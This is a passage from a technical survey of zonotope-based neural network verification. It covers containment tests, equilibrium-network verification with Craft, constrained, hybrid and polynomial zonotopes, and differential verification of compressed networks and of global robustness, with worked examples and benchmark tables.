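For example, let the outer set have center (0, 0), generators (1, 1) and (1, −1), and box errors (0.5, 0.5). Let the inner set have center (0.2, 0), generators (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, −0.1), and box errors (0.4, 0.2). The remainder is d = (0.1, 0). The inner generators have coefficients (0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.2) in terms of the outer generators, and the remainder has (0.05, 0.05). The row sums are 0.65 and 0.25. Both are at most 1, so the outer set contains the inner set.

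The test needs only a matrix inversion and matrix products. It never accepts a set that extends outside the outer set, but it can reject one that is contained. For instance, the outer set in the example can be rewritten as a plain zonotope, with its box errors as the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). When the test checks whether the original form contains the rewritten one, both row sums are 1.5, so it rejects containment even though the two sets are identical.

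The analysis handles linear layers more precisely than DiffAI because it first turns all box errors into generators. The new errors from ReLU then go into the box. Before the next round, a scaling-type order reduction brings the number of generators back to n, using PCA to choose their directions. For L rounds with n neurons, the total time grows with Ln³, compared with L²n³ for a plain zonotope.

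### Results on equilibrium networks

Müller and colleagues built these methods into a verifier, Craft, and compared it with SemiSDP, the most precise earlier verifier for such networks. SemiSDP uses semidefinite programming, a more general form of linear programming, and could not handle more than 87 neurons. On an MNIST network of that size, the results for the first 100 test images were as follows, with the average time per image:

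| Radius δ | Robust to attacks | SemiSDP | Craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 98, 1,388 s | 99, 1.4 s |
| 0.02 | 98 | 92, 1,187 s | 98, 2.7 s |
| 0.05 | 75 | 24, 600 s | 30, 15.8 s |
| 0.07 | 42 | 5, 388 s | 5, 14.5 s |
| 0.10 | 8 | 0, 214 s | 0, 9.8 s |

For small radii, Craft proved robustness for every image that attacks had failed on. At a radius of 0.05, neither an attack nor a proof succeeded for 45 images.

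Craft also handled larger networks. On a convolutional equilibrium network with 648 neurons, it proved robustness at δ = 0.05 for 68 of the 80 MNIST images that resisted attacks. On one with 800 neurons, it proved robustness at δ = 2/255 for 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 images, in 41 seconds each. Another test used a 100-neuron network that recommends one of five maneuvers to an aircraft. Craft split the input space into pieces, and the pieces on which it proved the recommendation constant cover 82.8% of the relevant region.

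In further runs on the 87-neuron network, Craft with the box alone found a containing set for all 100 images but proved none of them. With the generators alone, it still proved 30, but far fewer solver step sizes led to a containing set. Without the deliberate enlargement, it found a containing set for only 50 images and proved 9. Using DeepZ's slopes throughout instead of optimizing them reduced the number of images proved from 30 to 24.

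### Sharing proofs between inputs

Containment checks can also save computation on ordinary networks. Fischer and colleagues skip the rest of the analysis when the current set lies inside a box they have already proved safe (see the section on reducing generators). This is sound because the box contains every real value in the set. If the check fails, the analysis continues as usual, so no proof is lost.

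Such matches are surprisingly common, given that the input sets often barely overlap. A 2 × 2 patch whose pixels can take any value is not inside an L∞ ball of radius 0.1, but on the five-layer DiffAI network, the interval bounds for such patches lay inside those of the ball in 61% of cases after one layer and 83% after five. Fischer and colleagues suggest that this happens because the bounds become looser with depth, so larger sets can contain smaller ones, and because networks tend to map similar images to similar values.

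To prove an image robust to patches, the method first searches for the largest L∞ ball around the image that DeepZ can verify. It then reuses the ball's bounding box at an intermediate layer for every patch position. If the zonotope for a patch fits inside the box, the analysis can skip the remaining layers. Zonotopes fit more often at later layers, but then there are fewer layers left to skip. On an MNIST network with seven layers of 200 neurons, using a single box made the analysis 1.08 times as fast when the box was placed after layer 1, 1.83 times after layer 2 and 1.49 times after layer 4.

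Boxes at both layers 2 and 3 matched 94% of the patches and reduced the time per image from 2.1 to 1.1 seconds. Using four balls, each covering a quarter of the image, matched 95% but took 3.5 seconds, longer than using no boxes. On CIFAR-10, only about a third matched, partly because DeepZ could prove fewer than half of the patches. The largest gain was for small rotations combined with changes in contrast and brightness. When the analysis split these into ten pieces, sharing reduced the time from 38.5 to 13.4 seconds.

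Boxes made from training images can also be used for new images. For L∞ balls of radius 0.05 on a five-layer MNIST network, up to 25 boxes per label at each of layers 3 and 4 matched 59% of the test images. The time for the whole test set fell only from 292 to 243 seconds, because a match close to the output leaves little work to skip. Cutting corners off the boxes with linear constraints raised the share of matches to 64%, but the more complicated containment test used up the time saved by the extra matches.

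## Constrained, mixed-integer and polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope with a box term saves computation but remains convex and symmetric. Other extensions can describe more shapes, at the price of more computation. Constrained zonotopes restrict the noise symbols with linear conditions, mixed-integer hybrid zonotopes add symbols that can only be −1 or 1, and polynomial zonotopes multiply symbols together. Linear layers stay exact in all of them, because neurons still share symbols. The main difference in cost comes from bounding a neuron:

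| Set | Shapes it can represent | How to bound a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | some symmetric convex shapes with flat faces | add up absolute weights |
| Constrained zonotope | every bounded convex shape with flat faces | linear program |
| Mixed-integer hybrid zonotope | every finite union of such shapes | mixed-integer program |
| Polynomial zonotope | some curved and non-convex shapes | estimate the range of a polynomial |

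### Linear constraints on the symbols

A constrained zonotope consists of the points

c + Gε, with every entry of ε between −1 and 1 and Aε = b.

Each row of A and b is one linear equation that the noise symbols must satisfy. A linear layer changes c and G as before and leaves A and b unchanged.

The equations make the meet exact. Suppose that a neuron x has upper bound u and the analysis needs only the part of the set where x ≥ 0. It adds one new symbol and one equation:

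x = u/2 + (u/2)ε_new.

The right-hand side ranges over [0, u], so the equation allows exactly the points with x ≥ 0. In AI2's three-symbol example, where x₁ has upper bound 2, the equation for x₁ is

0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃ = 1 + ε₄.

AI2's narrowed zonotope kept a triangle of points with negative x₁. The constrained zonotope contains none of them.

However, the formula with absolute weights no longer gives tight bounds, because it ignores the equations. For x₁ it still returns [−2, 2] instead of [0, 2]. This is sound, since constraints only remove points, but each tight lower or upper bound requires a linear program, so a layer of 200 neurons needs 400 of them. Koeln, Bird and colleagues (2023) report that in *zonoLAB*, a MATLAB toolbox for these sets, a random three-dimensional zonotope with 200 generators took about one second to draw. A constrained zonotope with only 50 generators and 26 constraints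 took about a minute, because the program had to solve 15,432 linear programs.

### Constraints at ReLU

PyRAT, the verifier by Lemesle and colleagues, can add constraints to a zonotope at ReLUs. For an unstable neuron with input x and output y, the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x cut the DeepZ parallelogram down to the triangle. Giving each inequality its own symbol to absorb the slack turns it into an equation of the form above.

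In the sum-and-difference network, the DeepZ rule bounded the sum s of the two ReLU outputs h₁ and h₂ by [−1, 3]. Adding the constraints h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0 lets a linear program raise the lower bound to its true value, 0. The upper bound stays at 3, and no method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex set can lower it.

A dual estimate can replace the solver. It assigns each inequality a multiplier of at least 0, subtracts the multiplied left-hand sides from s, and bounds the remainder with the ordinary zonotope formula. The subtracted terms are nonnegative wherever the constraints hold, so the result is a valid lower bound on s. Multipliers of 0.5 leave half of s and give a bound of −0.5, while multipliers of 1 leave nothing and give a bound of 0. Poor multipliers loosen the bound but never make it invalid, so a program can stop improving them whenever it runs out of time.

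The comparison of splitting methods showed that constraints help PyRAT even without splitting. But a constrained zonotope is still convex, and the output set of a ReLU network usually isn't.

### Symbols that can only be −1 or 1

The mixed-integer hybrid zonotope by Bird and colleagues consists of the points

c + Gε + Hσ, with Aε + Bσ = d,

where every entry of ε lies between −1 and 1 and every entry of σ is either −1 or 1. Once the signs in σ are fixed, the terms Hσ and Bσ are constants, and what remains is a constrained zonotope with a shifted center and shifted equations. With N binary symbols, the set is the union of up to 2ᴺ such pieces. Many sign choices may give no piece at all, because no ε satisfies their equations.

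One binary symbol is enough for a ReLU, which has two straight pieces. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, construct its graph for inputs v between −a and a. They start with a parallelogram that lies above the graph:

v = (a/2)(ε₁ + ε₂)
x = (a/2)(1 + ε₁).

Its corners are (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a), so its bottom and right-hand sides together are the graph of ReLU. Two shifted copies of this parallelogram lie on the other side of the graph, one below the flat piece and one to the right of the diagonal piece. A single pair of formulas describes both copies:

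v = (a/2)(ε₃ + ε₄) + aσ
x = (a/2)(ε₃ + σ).

The ReLU is the intersection of the first parallelogram with the two copies, so the two constraints are that both pairs of formulas give the same v and the same x.

Checking the two values of σ shows that the formulas are correct. If σ is −1, the second formula for x gives at most 0 and the first gives at least 0, so x is 0 and v lies between −a and 0. If σ is 1, the first pair implies v ≤ x and the second implies v ≥ x, so x equals v and both lie between 0 and a. One ReLU takes 4 continuous generators, 1 binary generator and 2 constraints.

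If σ could take any value between −1 and 1, the same equations would describe the triangle with corners (−a, 0), (0, 0) and (a, a), which is the tightest convex enclosure of the exact graph.

### Encoding a whole network

For a network with N ReLUs, the construction places N of these graphs side by side. That takes 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and 2N constraints. The graphs are not yet connected, so one more equation per ReLU requires its input to equal the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus the bias. The inputs bring their own n_x symbols. The total is

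n_x + 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and 3N constraints.

The main theorem by Ortiz and colleagues omits n_x, but their examples include it, as does the count by Koeln and colleagues. The last linear layer only transforms the generators and adds nothing.

The sum-and-difference network has 2 inputs and 2 ReLUs, so the set representing it needs 10 continuous generators, 2 binary generators and 6 constraints. The four sign choices for the binary generators correspond to the four cases from splitting both neurons. The set contains exactly the network's input-output pairs, and the range of s is exactly [0, 2].

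The networks encoded by Ortiz and colleagues compare with it as follows:

| Network and layer sizes | ReLUs | Continuous | Binary | Constraints | Non-empty pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum and difference, 2-2-1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Digits 1 and 7, 784-5-5-1 | 10 | 824 | 10 | 30 | – |
| Controller, 2-8-4-1 | 12 | 50 | 12 | 36 | 32 of 4,096 |
| cos x₁ + sin x₂, 2-20-10-10-1 | 40 | 162 | 40 | 120 | 829 of 2⁴⁰ |

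The set is exact only if [−a, a] contains every input that a ReLU can receive. Otherwise, the equations have no solution for inputs outside that interval, and the set omits them without warning. In the sum-and-difference network, a = 2 is large enough. With a = 0.5, the set would contain only inputs with |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.5, and a verifier would wrongly conclude that s never exceeds 1. In zonoLAB the user chooses a, and can choose it safely by first computing bounds for every neuron with a sound method such as DeepZ. A value far above those bounds is also safe, but it enlarges the triangles that a solver gets when it relaxes the binary symbols, which can slow the solver.

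A mixed-integer hybrid zonotope built once for a large input box can be reused for every smaller input set inside it. This is an advantage over the forward pass of DeepZ, whose slopes depend on the input set. To reuse the zonotope, the verifier intersects it with the new input set, which adds one equation per input. The verifier can likewise intersect it with an unsafe output region, which leaves exactly the inputs that lead there and so describes all counterexamples.

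### Why an exact set is still hard to use

Building the set takes only matrix operations, and its representation grows linearly with the number of ReLUs. Bounding an output is harder, because it requires maximizing a linear function over all allowed values of ε and σ, which is a mixed-integer linear program with N binary variables. For ReLU networks, this is essentially the MILP from the section on failed proofs, written in another notation, and it has the same exponential worst case.

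Testing for emptiness is just as hard. To prove safety, a verifier must show that the intersection of the output set and the unsafe set is empty. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) formulates this test as a minimization, which drops the limits on the continuous symbols, keeps the equations, and finds the solution whose largest absolute entry is smallest. The set is empty exactly when that value is greater than 1.

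The worst case did not occur in the published examples. For the network with 40 ReLUs, only 829 of the roughly 10¹² sign choices gave a non-empty piece. Each piece corresponds to a pattern of active and inactive ReLUs that some input produces, and a network with two inputs can produce relatively few patterns. This limit does not apply to a network that takes thousands of pixels as input.

Ortiz and colleagues also tested images, using a very small network with 10 ReLUs trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. It classified 99.5% of 2,163 test images correctly. The input set was a box around the average 1 or the average 7, in which each pixel could vary by a fraction of its standard deviation. The exact output ranges showed that a fraction of about 0.3 was enough to cause misclassifications, although people could still recognize the digits. An ordinary zonotope could not have shown this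 by itself, because its output range might have crossed the decision threshold only because of approximation error.

### Exact sets in feedback loops

Much of this work comes from control engineering, where the networks are often small. The network reads the state x of a physical system and returns a control input u, and the state one step later is

x_next = Ax + Bu,

where A and B are fixed matrices. The verifier has to enclose the states reachable after each step. Treating Ax and Bu as independent would lose precision, since u depends on x, just as the two branches of a residual block depend on the same value. A set of input-output pairs keeps this link.

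Zhang and Xu compute the reachable sets exactly by following AI2's scheme but using an exact cut and an exact union for every unstable neuron. Each union copies all earlier symbols for both parts, so the number of binary generators can grow to about 2ᴺ. The encoding by Ortiz and colleagues avoids this growth by adding one binary symbol per ReLU.

The first test by Zhang and Xu used a double integrator, a simple model of an object whose acceleration the controller sets. The controller was a three-layer ReLU network, and the analysis covered two time steps. The error compares the size of the last computed set with that of the exact one:

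| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer hybrid zonotopes | 0.146 s | 0 |
| Lists of constrained zonotopes | 0.312 s | 0 |
| Linear programs | 0.032 s | 3.34 |
| Linear programs, initial set split | 2.297 s | 0.23 |
| Semidefinite programs | 108.77 s | 0.79 |
| Semidefinite programs, initial set split | 5,222.91 s | 0.33 |

Checking that the system avoids a star-shaped unsafe region took another 0.016 seconds, compared with 0.063 for the lists of constrained zonotopes. The two checks used different solvers, so the representation may not account for the whole difference. The paper gives the number of layers in the controller but not the number of neurons, which makes it hard to predict the times for larger networks.

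To limit the growth, Zhang and Xu replace some binary symbols with continuous ones, which gives a set that always contains the original. They claim that relaxing all of the binary symbols in their sets gives the convex hull, the tightest convex enclosure, but their proof covers only the unions and not the cuts between them. For example, the L-shaped set made of the segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1) has a triangle as its convex hull. Keeping only points whose first coordinate is at least as large as the second reduces the L to one segment, but the part of the triangle that remains includes (0.5, 0.5). A cut after a relaxation can therefore keep points outside the hull of the true set, so the relaxation is sound but not always the tightest. It didn't save time either in their second test, one step of a four-dimensional vehicle model. The exact set took 0.062 seconds,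 and the relaxed one took 0.079 seconds with an error of 0.08.

Ortiz and colleagues analyzed five steps of a double integrator controlled by the 12-ReLU network in the table above. They had trained the network on 10,201 examples to imitate model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimization problem. Each step adds another copy of the network, so the final set had 60 binary generators, but only 8 combinations of their signs were possible. Each combination corresponds to a sequence of linear control laws, and the shared symbols show which starting states lead to which sequence. The analysis confirmed that every start with a position between 2.5 and 3 and a speed of at most 0.25 reaches the target region. They report no running times.

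Measurements by Koeln and colleagues show how the work can grow over a longer period. Their example is a system whose motion involves a sine function, under a simple controller that is not a neural network. The last column gives the time to find the non-empty pieces and draw them:

| Step | Continuous | Binary | Constraints | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 44 | 59 | 38 | 1.1 s |
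| 4 | 406 | 176 | 236 | 226 | 12.4 s |
| 8 | 810 | 352 | 472 | 672 | 62.9 s |
| 12 | 1,214 | 528 | 708 | 4,732 | 482.3 s |

The description grows by the same amount at every step, but the number of pieces grows sevenfold between steps 8 and 12. Claims that these sets grow linearly refer to the size of the description. A verifier that only has to return yes or no need not list every piece, so it may finish sooner.

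### Training a network until its exact output set is safe

An emptiness test returns only yes or no, which gives training no direction in which to change the weights. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, turn it into a number. They let chosen symbols of the input set range over [−r, r] instead of [−1, 1], so that r enlarges or shrinks the input set. A mixed-integer program then finds r*, the smallest r at which the network's output set still touches the unsafe region. The original input set corresponds to r = 1, so the network is safe exactly if r* is greater than 1. The loss is

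1 − r*,

and a negative loss is a proof.

Suppose that outputs of the sum-and-difference network between 1.5 and 10 are unsafe. For inputs in [−r, r]², the largest value of s is 2r, which reaches 1.5 at r* = 0.75. The loss is 0.25, so the network is unsafe. If training multiplied the output weights by 0.7, the largest value would be 1.4r. Then r* would be about 1.07 and the loss about −0.07, which would prove the network safe.

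In each training round, a linear program supplies the gradient. Training stops once a mixed-integer program confirms that no input in the set leads to the unsafe region. Setting all output weights to zero can also make a network safe, so in practice the loss has to be combined with one that rewards useful behavior.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues also train their barrier certificates on whole sets, as described in the previous section, but they use ordinary zonotopes, which over-approximate the outputs. Their training can therefore reject a safe network because the enclosure is too loose. The exact set avoids this, and it allows both the input set and the unsafe region to be non-convex. Chung and Kousik report that the method is fast for networks with up to 240 neurons. They used it to train a controller that keeps a system inside a non-convex region and to plan safe parking maneuvers for a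 drifting car. DeepZ handled 88,500 neurons in 2018, but only approximately.

### Multiplying symbols

Polynomial zonotopes address a different weakness of affine forms, which cannot express products of symbols. In the example by Comba and Stolfi, affine arithmetic could only bound 25 − ε₁² by [24, 26]. A polynomial zonotope keeps the squared term, and since ε₁² lies between 0 and 1, it gives the exact bounds [24, 25].

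A polynomial zonotope represents each neuron's value as a polynomial in shared symbols plus a weighted sum of independent ones. For example, the pair (ε₁, ε₁²) describes a piece of a parabola, which is non-convex. Sums and products of such polynomials are again polynomials, so any network operation built from additions and multiplications is exact.

Polynomial zonotopes are harder to bound than affine forms because their terms depend on each other. The usual shortcut is to bound each term separately, which gives [−1, 2] for ε₁² − ε₁, although the true range is [−0.25, 2].

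The number of terms also grows quickly with the number of symbols. A polynomial of degree 4 has at most 15 terms with two symbols, but it can have about 16 billion with 784, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. Programs therefore limit the degree and move small terms into the independent part, or apply the method only to input sets with few parameters.

### Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials

Activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh are not polynomials, so the analysis still has to approximate them. It bounds the neuron's input by an interval, chooses a polynomial close to the function on that interval, and adds an independent symbol that covers the largest error. The chord rule for tanh in the section on DeepZ is the degree-one version of this step.

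Most tools choose the Taylor polynomial, which matches the function and its derivatives at the center of the interval. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that this choice fails on wide intervals. The sigmoid is smooth at every real number, but as a function of complex numbers it becomes infinite at ±πi, a distance of π from 0. Taylor polynomials centered at 0 converge to the sigmoid only within that distance. On a wider interval, raising the degree makes the error worse. A steeper sigmoid, with input x/τ for a small τ, reduces the distance to πτ.

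A Chebyshev polynomial instead matches the function at points spread over the whole interval. Its error shrinks geometrically as the degree rises, however wide the interval is, although wider intervals need a higher degree. For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], the largest errors are:

| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

For a sound analysis, the program also needs a guaranteed bound on the error. If the interval has half-width w and the derivative of order N + 1 never exceeds M in absolute value, the error of the Chebyshev polynomial of degree N is at most

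M wᴺ⁺¹ / ((N + 1)! 2ᴺ).

The corresponding bound for the Taylor polynomial is 2ᴺ times as large, or 16 times at degree 4. Xie and Alanwar compute several valid bounds of this kind for both methods and use the smallest.

The gains in complete analyses are much smaller than those in the table. On TORA, a standard control benchmark, with a sigmoid controller, the two methods agree to eight digits for the published set of starting states. They differ only when that set is much larger. The degree-4 Taylor analysis fails when the box is more than 76 times as wide as the published one, and the Chebyshev analysis fails at 102 times. With a tanh controller, the limits are 108 and 181. For three other systems, the Chebyshev limit is only 7% to 22% higher than the Taylor limit. Xie and Alanwar attribute these small gains to storing error terms as a box after each step, which limits both methods.

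They also revised their earlier results. Their first runs showed gains of 33% to 38% in closed loops, but those runs used unnecessarily loose error bounds for the Taylor method. With better bounds for both methods, the gains fell to between 9% and 22%.

On image classification, they tested a tanh network with six hidden layers of 200 neurons and 97.1% accuracy on MNIST. The input set had two parameters, a brightness change of up to 0.3 and a contrast change of up to 30%, each applied to all pixels together. For 60 test digits, the degree-4 Chebyshev analysis proved robustness over 1.12 times as much of this range, on average, as the Taylor analysis, while interval analysis could not prove robustness for any of it. The comparison does not include an ordinary zonotope analysis, so it doesn't measure how much the polynomial terms contribute.

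A separate test on softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, does compare degrees. For three scores centered at 1.5, 0 and −1, the most likely class stays the same as long as no score changes by more than 0.75. The largest change for which this could be proved was 0.456 with intervals, 0.614 with a Chebyshev polynomial of degree 1, and 0.622 with one of degree 4. Most of the improvement over intervals therefore came from the shared symbols, and the higher degree added little.

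Splitting the input set can help as much as using a better polynomial. On a classifier with two inputs, the Taylor analysis left 24.7% of the input area unproved and the Chebyshev analysis left 23.6%. Splitting every input box in two reduced the Taylor figure to 22.1% but doubled the computation. Xie and Alanwar found no gain from Chebyshev polynomials on ReLU networks, where the difficulty is a corner at zero rather than a smooth curve.

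## Bounding the difference between two runs of a network

The properties in the previous sections concern one run of a network, but some properties compare two. For example, engineers may shrink a network to fit on a small device and need proof that the small version gives nearly the same outputs as the original. This is an equivalence property, which compares two networks on the same input. Global robustness compares one network's outputs on two nearby inputs, which can lie anywhere in the input domain. In both cases, a verifier has to bound the difference between two runs, and analyzing each run separately usually gives a very loose bound.

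### Errors that should cancel

The sum-and-difference network and an exact copy of it always give equal outputs on the same inputs in [−1, 1]. But the DeepZ rule bounds each output by [−1, 3], and subtracting one interval from the other gives [−4, 4] for the difference.

Using the same noise symbols for the inputs of both runs helps. The two outputs are then

s = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄
s′ = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₅ + 0.5ε₆,

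where ε₃ to ε₆ cover the ReLU errors. The input symbol ε₁ cancels in the difference, but the ReLU errors add up and leave bounds of [−2, 2].

Reusing ε₃ and ε₄ in the second run would reduce the difference to 0, but this is sound only if the second run is an exact copy of the first. Otherwise, the two ReLUs can have different errors.

Differential verification avoids the problem by tracking the difference through every layer. Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced it in 2020 with the tool ReluDiff, which bounds the difference from below and above by linear functions of the input. Teuber, Kern and colleagues extended the method to zonotopes in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024).

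### A third zonotope for the difference

The method of Teuber and colleagues uses three zonotopes that share the same noise symbols. One encloses the values x of a layer in the first run, another encloses the values y of the same layer in the second run, and the third encloses the difference d = x − y. For any real pair of runs, one choice of noise-symbol values gives the correct x, y and d together. For two networks with the same input, d starts at 0.

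Suppose that the next linear layer computes W₁x + b₁ in the first run and W₂y + b₂ in the second. Substituting x = y + d gives

(W₁x + b₁) − (W₂y + b₂) = W₁d + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term propagates the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the difference that this layer introduces. All three are affine, so the rule adds no error. If both runs use the same network, only W₁d remains.

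The ReLU rule depends on the state of the neuron in each run. Call a neuron active if its input is never negative and inactive if it is never positive. For single neurons x and y, the new difference is as follows:

| First run | Second run | ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 |
| active | active | d |
| active | inactive | x |
| inactive | active | −y |
| unstable | inactive | DeepZ form of ReLU(x) |
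| inactive | unstable | minus the DeepZ form of ReLU(y) |
| unstable | active | d − λx + μ + με_new |
| active | unstable | d + λy − μ + με_new |
| unstable | unstable | a scaled copy of d plus a new symbol |

The first six rows follow by substitution and need no symbols beyond those already in the two runs. For the seventh, ReLU(x) − y equals d + max(0, −x). The last term is a ReLU applied to −x, so the DeepZ rule covers it with slope λ = −l/(u − l) and the usual μ, where l and u are the bounds of x. The eighth row follows in the same way with the roles of x and y swapped, using the bounds of y.

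When both neurons are unstable, the rule uses the fact that ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart. The new difference therefore lies between 0 and d. If d ranges over [−r, r], the rule returns

0.5d + (r/2)ε_new.

For uneven bounds, the slope and the constant change, and the weight of the new symbol is half the largest possible absolute value of d. This weight depends on how far apart the runs can be, not on how widely each neuron varies. It is 0 for two identical runs, so the analysis proves that their outputs are equal.

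### One neuron in two networks

Suppose compression changes a weight in the first neuron of the sum-and-difference network from 1 to 0.9. The original neuron computes x = ε₁ + ε₂, and the compressed one computes y = 0.9ε₁ + ε₂. The difference is d = 0.1ε₁, with bounds [−0.1, 0.1].

Both neurons are unstable. With r = 0.1, the rule gives

ReLU(x) − ReLU(y): 0.05ε₁ + 0.05ε_new, with bounds [−0.1, 0.1].

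These bounds are exact. Subtracting the two DeepZ forms would instead give

0.025 + 0.05ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ − 0.475ε₄, with bounds [−1, 1.05],

which is more than ten times as wide.

The second neuron is the same in both networks, so its difference is 0. Now suppose that compression also changes the output weight on this neuron from 1 to 0.9. The linear rule multiplies the weight difference, 0.1, by the neuron's affine form in the compressed network, 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₆. The difference between the final outputs is then

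0.05 + 0.1ε₁ − 0.05ε₂ + 0.05ε_new + 0.05ε₆, with bounds [−0.2, 0.3].

The true range is [−0.1, 0.29]. The ReLU error ε₆ has returned, but with a tenth of its original weight.

### Proving that a compressed network is equivalent

To prove that two networks' outputs differ by at most a given tolerance, a verifier only has to check the interval bounds of the last difference zonotope. If the check fails, VeryDiff, the tool by Teuber and colleagues, splits the input set and tries again. They tested it on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, where the second network was a pruned version of the first, with some of its weights or neurons removed. The table gives the number of cases in which each tool proved equivalence:

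| Tool | ACAS Xu | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 352 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 175 |
| Marabou | 110 | 10 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and Marabou are general verifiers, which can handle the task if a user joins the two networks into one. NNEquiv is an earlier equivalence checker that relies on linear programs and does not track differences. In a separate comparison, VeryDiff also proved more cases than NeuroDiff, the successor of ReluDiff: 169 against 121 on ACAS Xu, and 457 against 410 on MNIST.

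The difference zonotope accounts for much of this advantage. On the MNIST benchmark, VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many cases with it as without it. α,β-CROWN was better at disproving equivalence. It found 110 counterexamples on MNIST, while VeryDiff found 62.

For classifiers, choosing the same label may matter more than producing close outputs. The difference zonotope did not help VeryDiff check that the labels match, and it slowed the tool down. Suppose VeryDiff proves with the zonotope that compression changes one label's lead over another by at most 0.5. If the original lead can be as small as 0.1, the compressed network might still choose the other label. Tightening the bound does not solve this problem, because the original lead can be arbitrarily close to 0.

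Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same label only where the original network is confident. A network's confidence is its largest softmax probability. If it is at least τ, every other label has a probability of at most 1 − τ, so the winning score leads every other score by at least

ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

For τ = 0.9 this lead is about 2.2, and a change of 0.5 cannot reverse it. The condition is exact for two labels but loose for more. With five labels, scores that meet it can have a confidence of only 0.69, so the verifier has to prove more than the property requires.

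Difference zonotopes also helped verify this property. On networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. Where both succeeded, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of more than 300.

### Global robustness

Requiring every pair of nearby inputs to receive the same label is too strict. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a decision boundary, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. Athavale and colleagues again use confidence to exclude such pairs, in two versions of the property. For inputs x and y that differ by at most δ in each coordinate:

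- The asymmetric version requires the same label if the confidence at x is above τ.
- The symmetric version requires it only if the confidence at both x and y is above τ.

For example, if a network labels an image "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60%, the pair violates only the asymmetric property at τ = 0.8. The symmetric property suits systems that reject uncertain results or pass them to a person.

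The linear and ReLU rules carry over from equivalence checking, but the two runs now start from different inputs. Take an input in [0, 1] and δ = 0.1. Several obvious encodings fail:

- Using 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ for both x and y makes them always equal, so the analysis ignores the pairs it is meant to check.
- Using separate symbols for x and y allows differences of up to 1.
- Setting y to x + 0.1ε₂ lets y range over [−0.1, 1.1], which includes inputs outside the domain.

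Athavale and colleagues instead give both inputs a shared symbol and a small symbol of their own:

x = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₂
y = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₃
d = 0.05ε₂ − 0.05ε₃.

This describes exactly the pairs in [0, 1] that differ by at most 0.1. The shared symbol sets a point between 0.05 and 0.95, and each input lies within 0.05 of it.

A verifier can split the problem by splitting the range of ε₁ at 0. This gives two overlapping pieces, [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1], and every allowed pair lies in at least one of them. If the verifier instead cut the domain at 0.5 and checked each half separately, it would miss pairs such as 0.47 and 0.54.

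The final check solves a linear program for each pair of different labels j and k. A solution is a set of noise-symbol values at which j has the highest score in the first run and k has the highest score in the second, each by at least the margin that the confidence condition implies. (In the asymmetric version, k only needs the highest score.) The difference zonotope must also equal the difference between the two outputs. If no pair of labels has a solution, the network is globally robust.

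Athavale and colleagues built this into a tool called TwoSafe and tested it on four networks. Law predicts whether students will pass the bar exam and has only 7 ReLUs. The LHC network has 80 and the ACAS Xu network 300. HAR, which recognizes human activities from 561 sensor values, has 500. The table shows a selection of the results, with a limit of two hours per run. A time means that TwoSafe proved the property:

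| Network | δ | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.7 | timeout | timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample |
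| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | 11 s |

The comparison method was a 2024 verifier that joins two copies of the network and passes them to Marabou. Its published tests used networks with at most 15 ReLUs. It proved the Law properties in about two seconds but none of the others. It always ran out of memory on HAR, and it either timed out or returned false counterexamples on the LHC and ACAS Xu networks. The false counterexamples occurred because its softmax approximation can be off by up to 0.40 for five labels.

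The asymmetric property implies the symmetric one at the same τ, so trying the asymmetric one first can save time. On the LHC network at τ = 0.9, this takes 0.7 seconds instead of 38. The implication also means that the symmetric counterexample on HAR disproves the asymmetric property, which TwoSafe could not decide directly.

The HAR result is the strongest, since it covers the entire normalized input space and needed no splitting. But the network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier. Although the ACAS Xu result is called "global," three of the five inputs could vary by at most 0.08 after scaling, and the symmetric proofs still needed between 2,838 and 168,798 splits. A quick search found no input in this region that reaches the required confidence, and if none exists, the property holds trivially.

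### Errors from quantization

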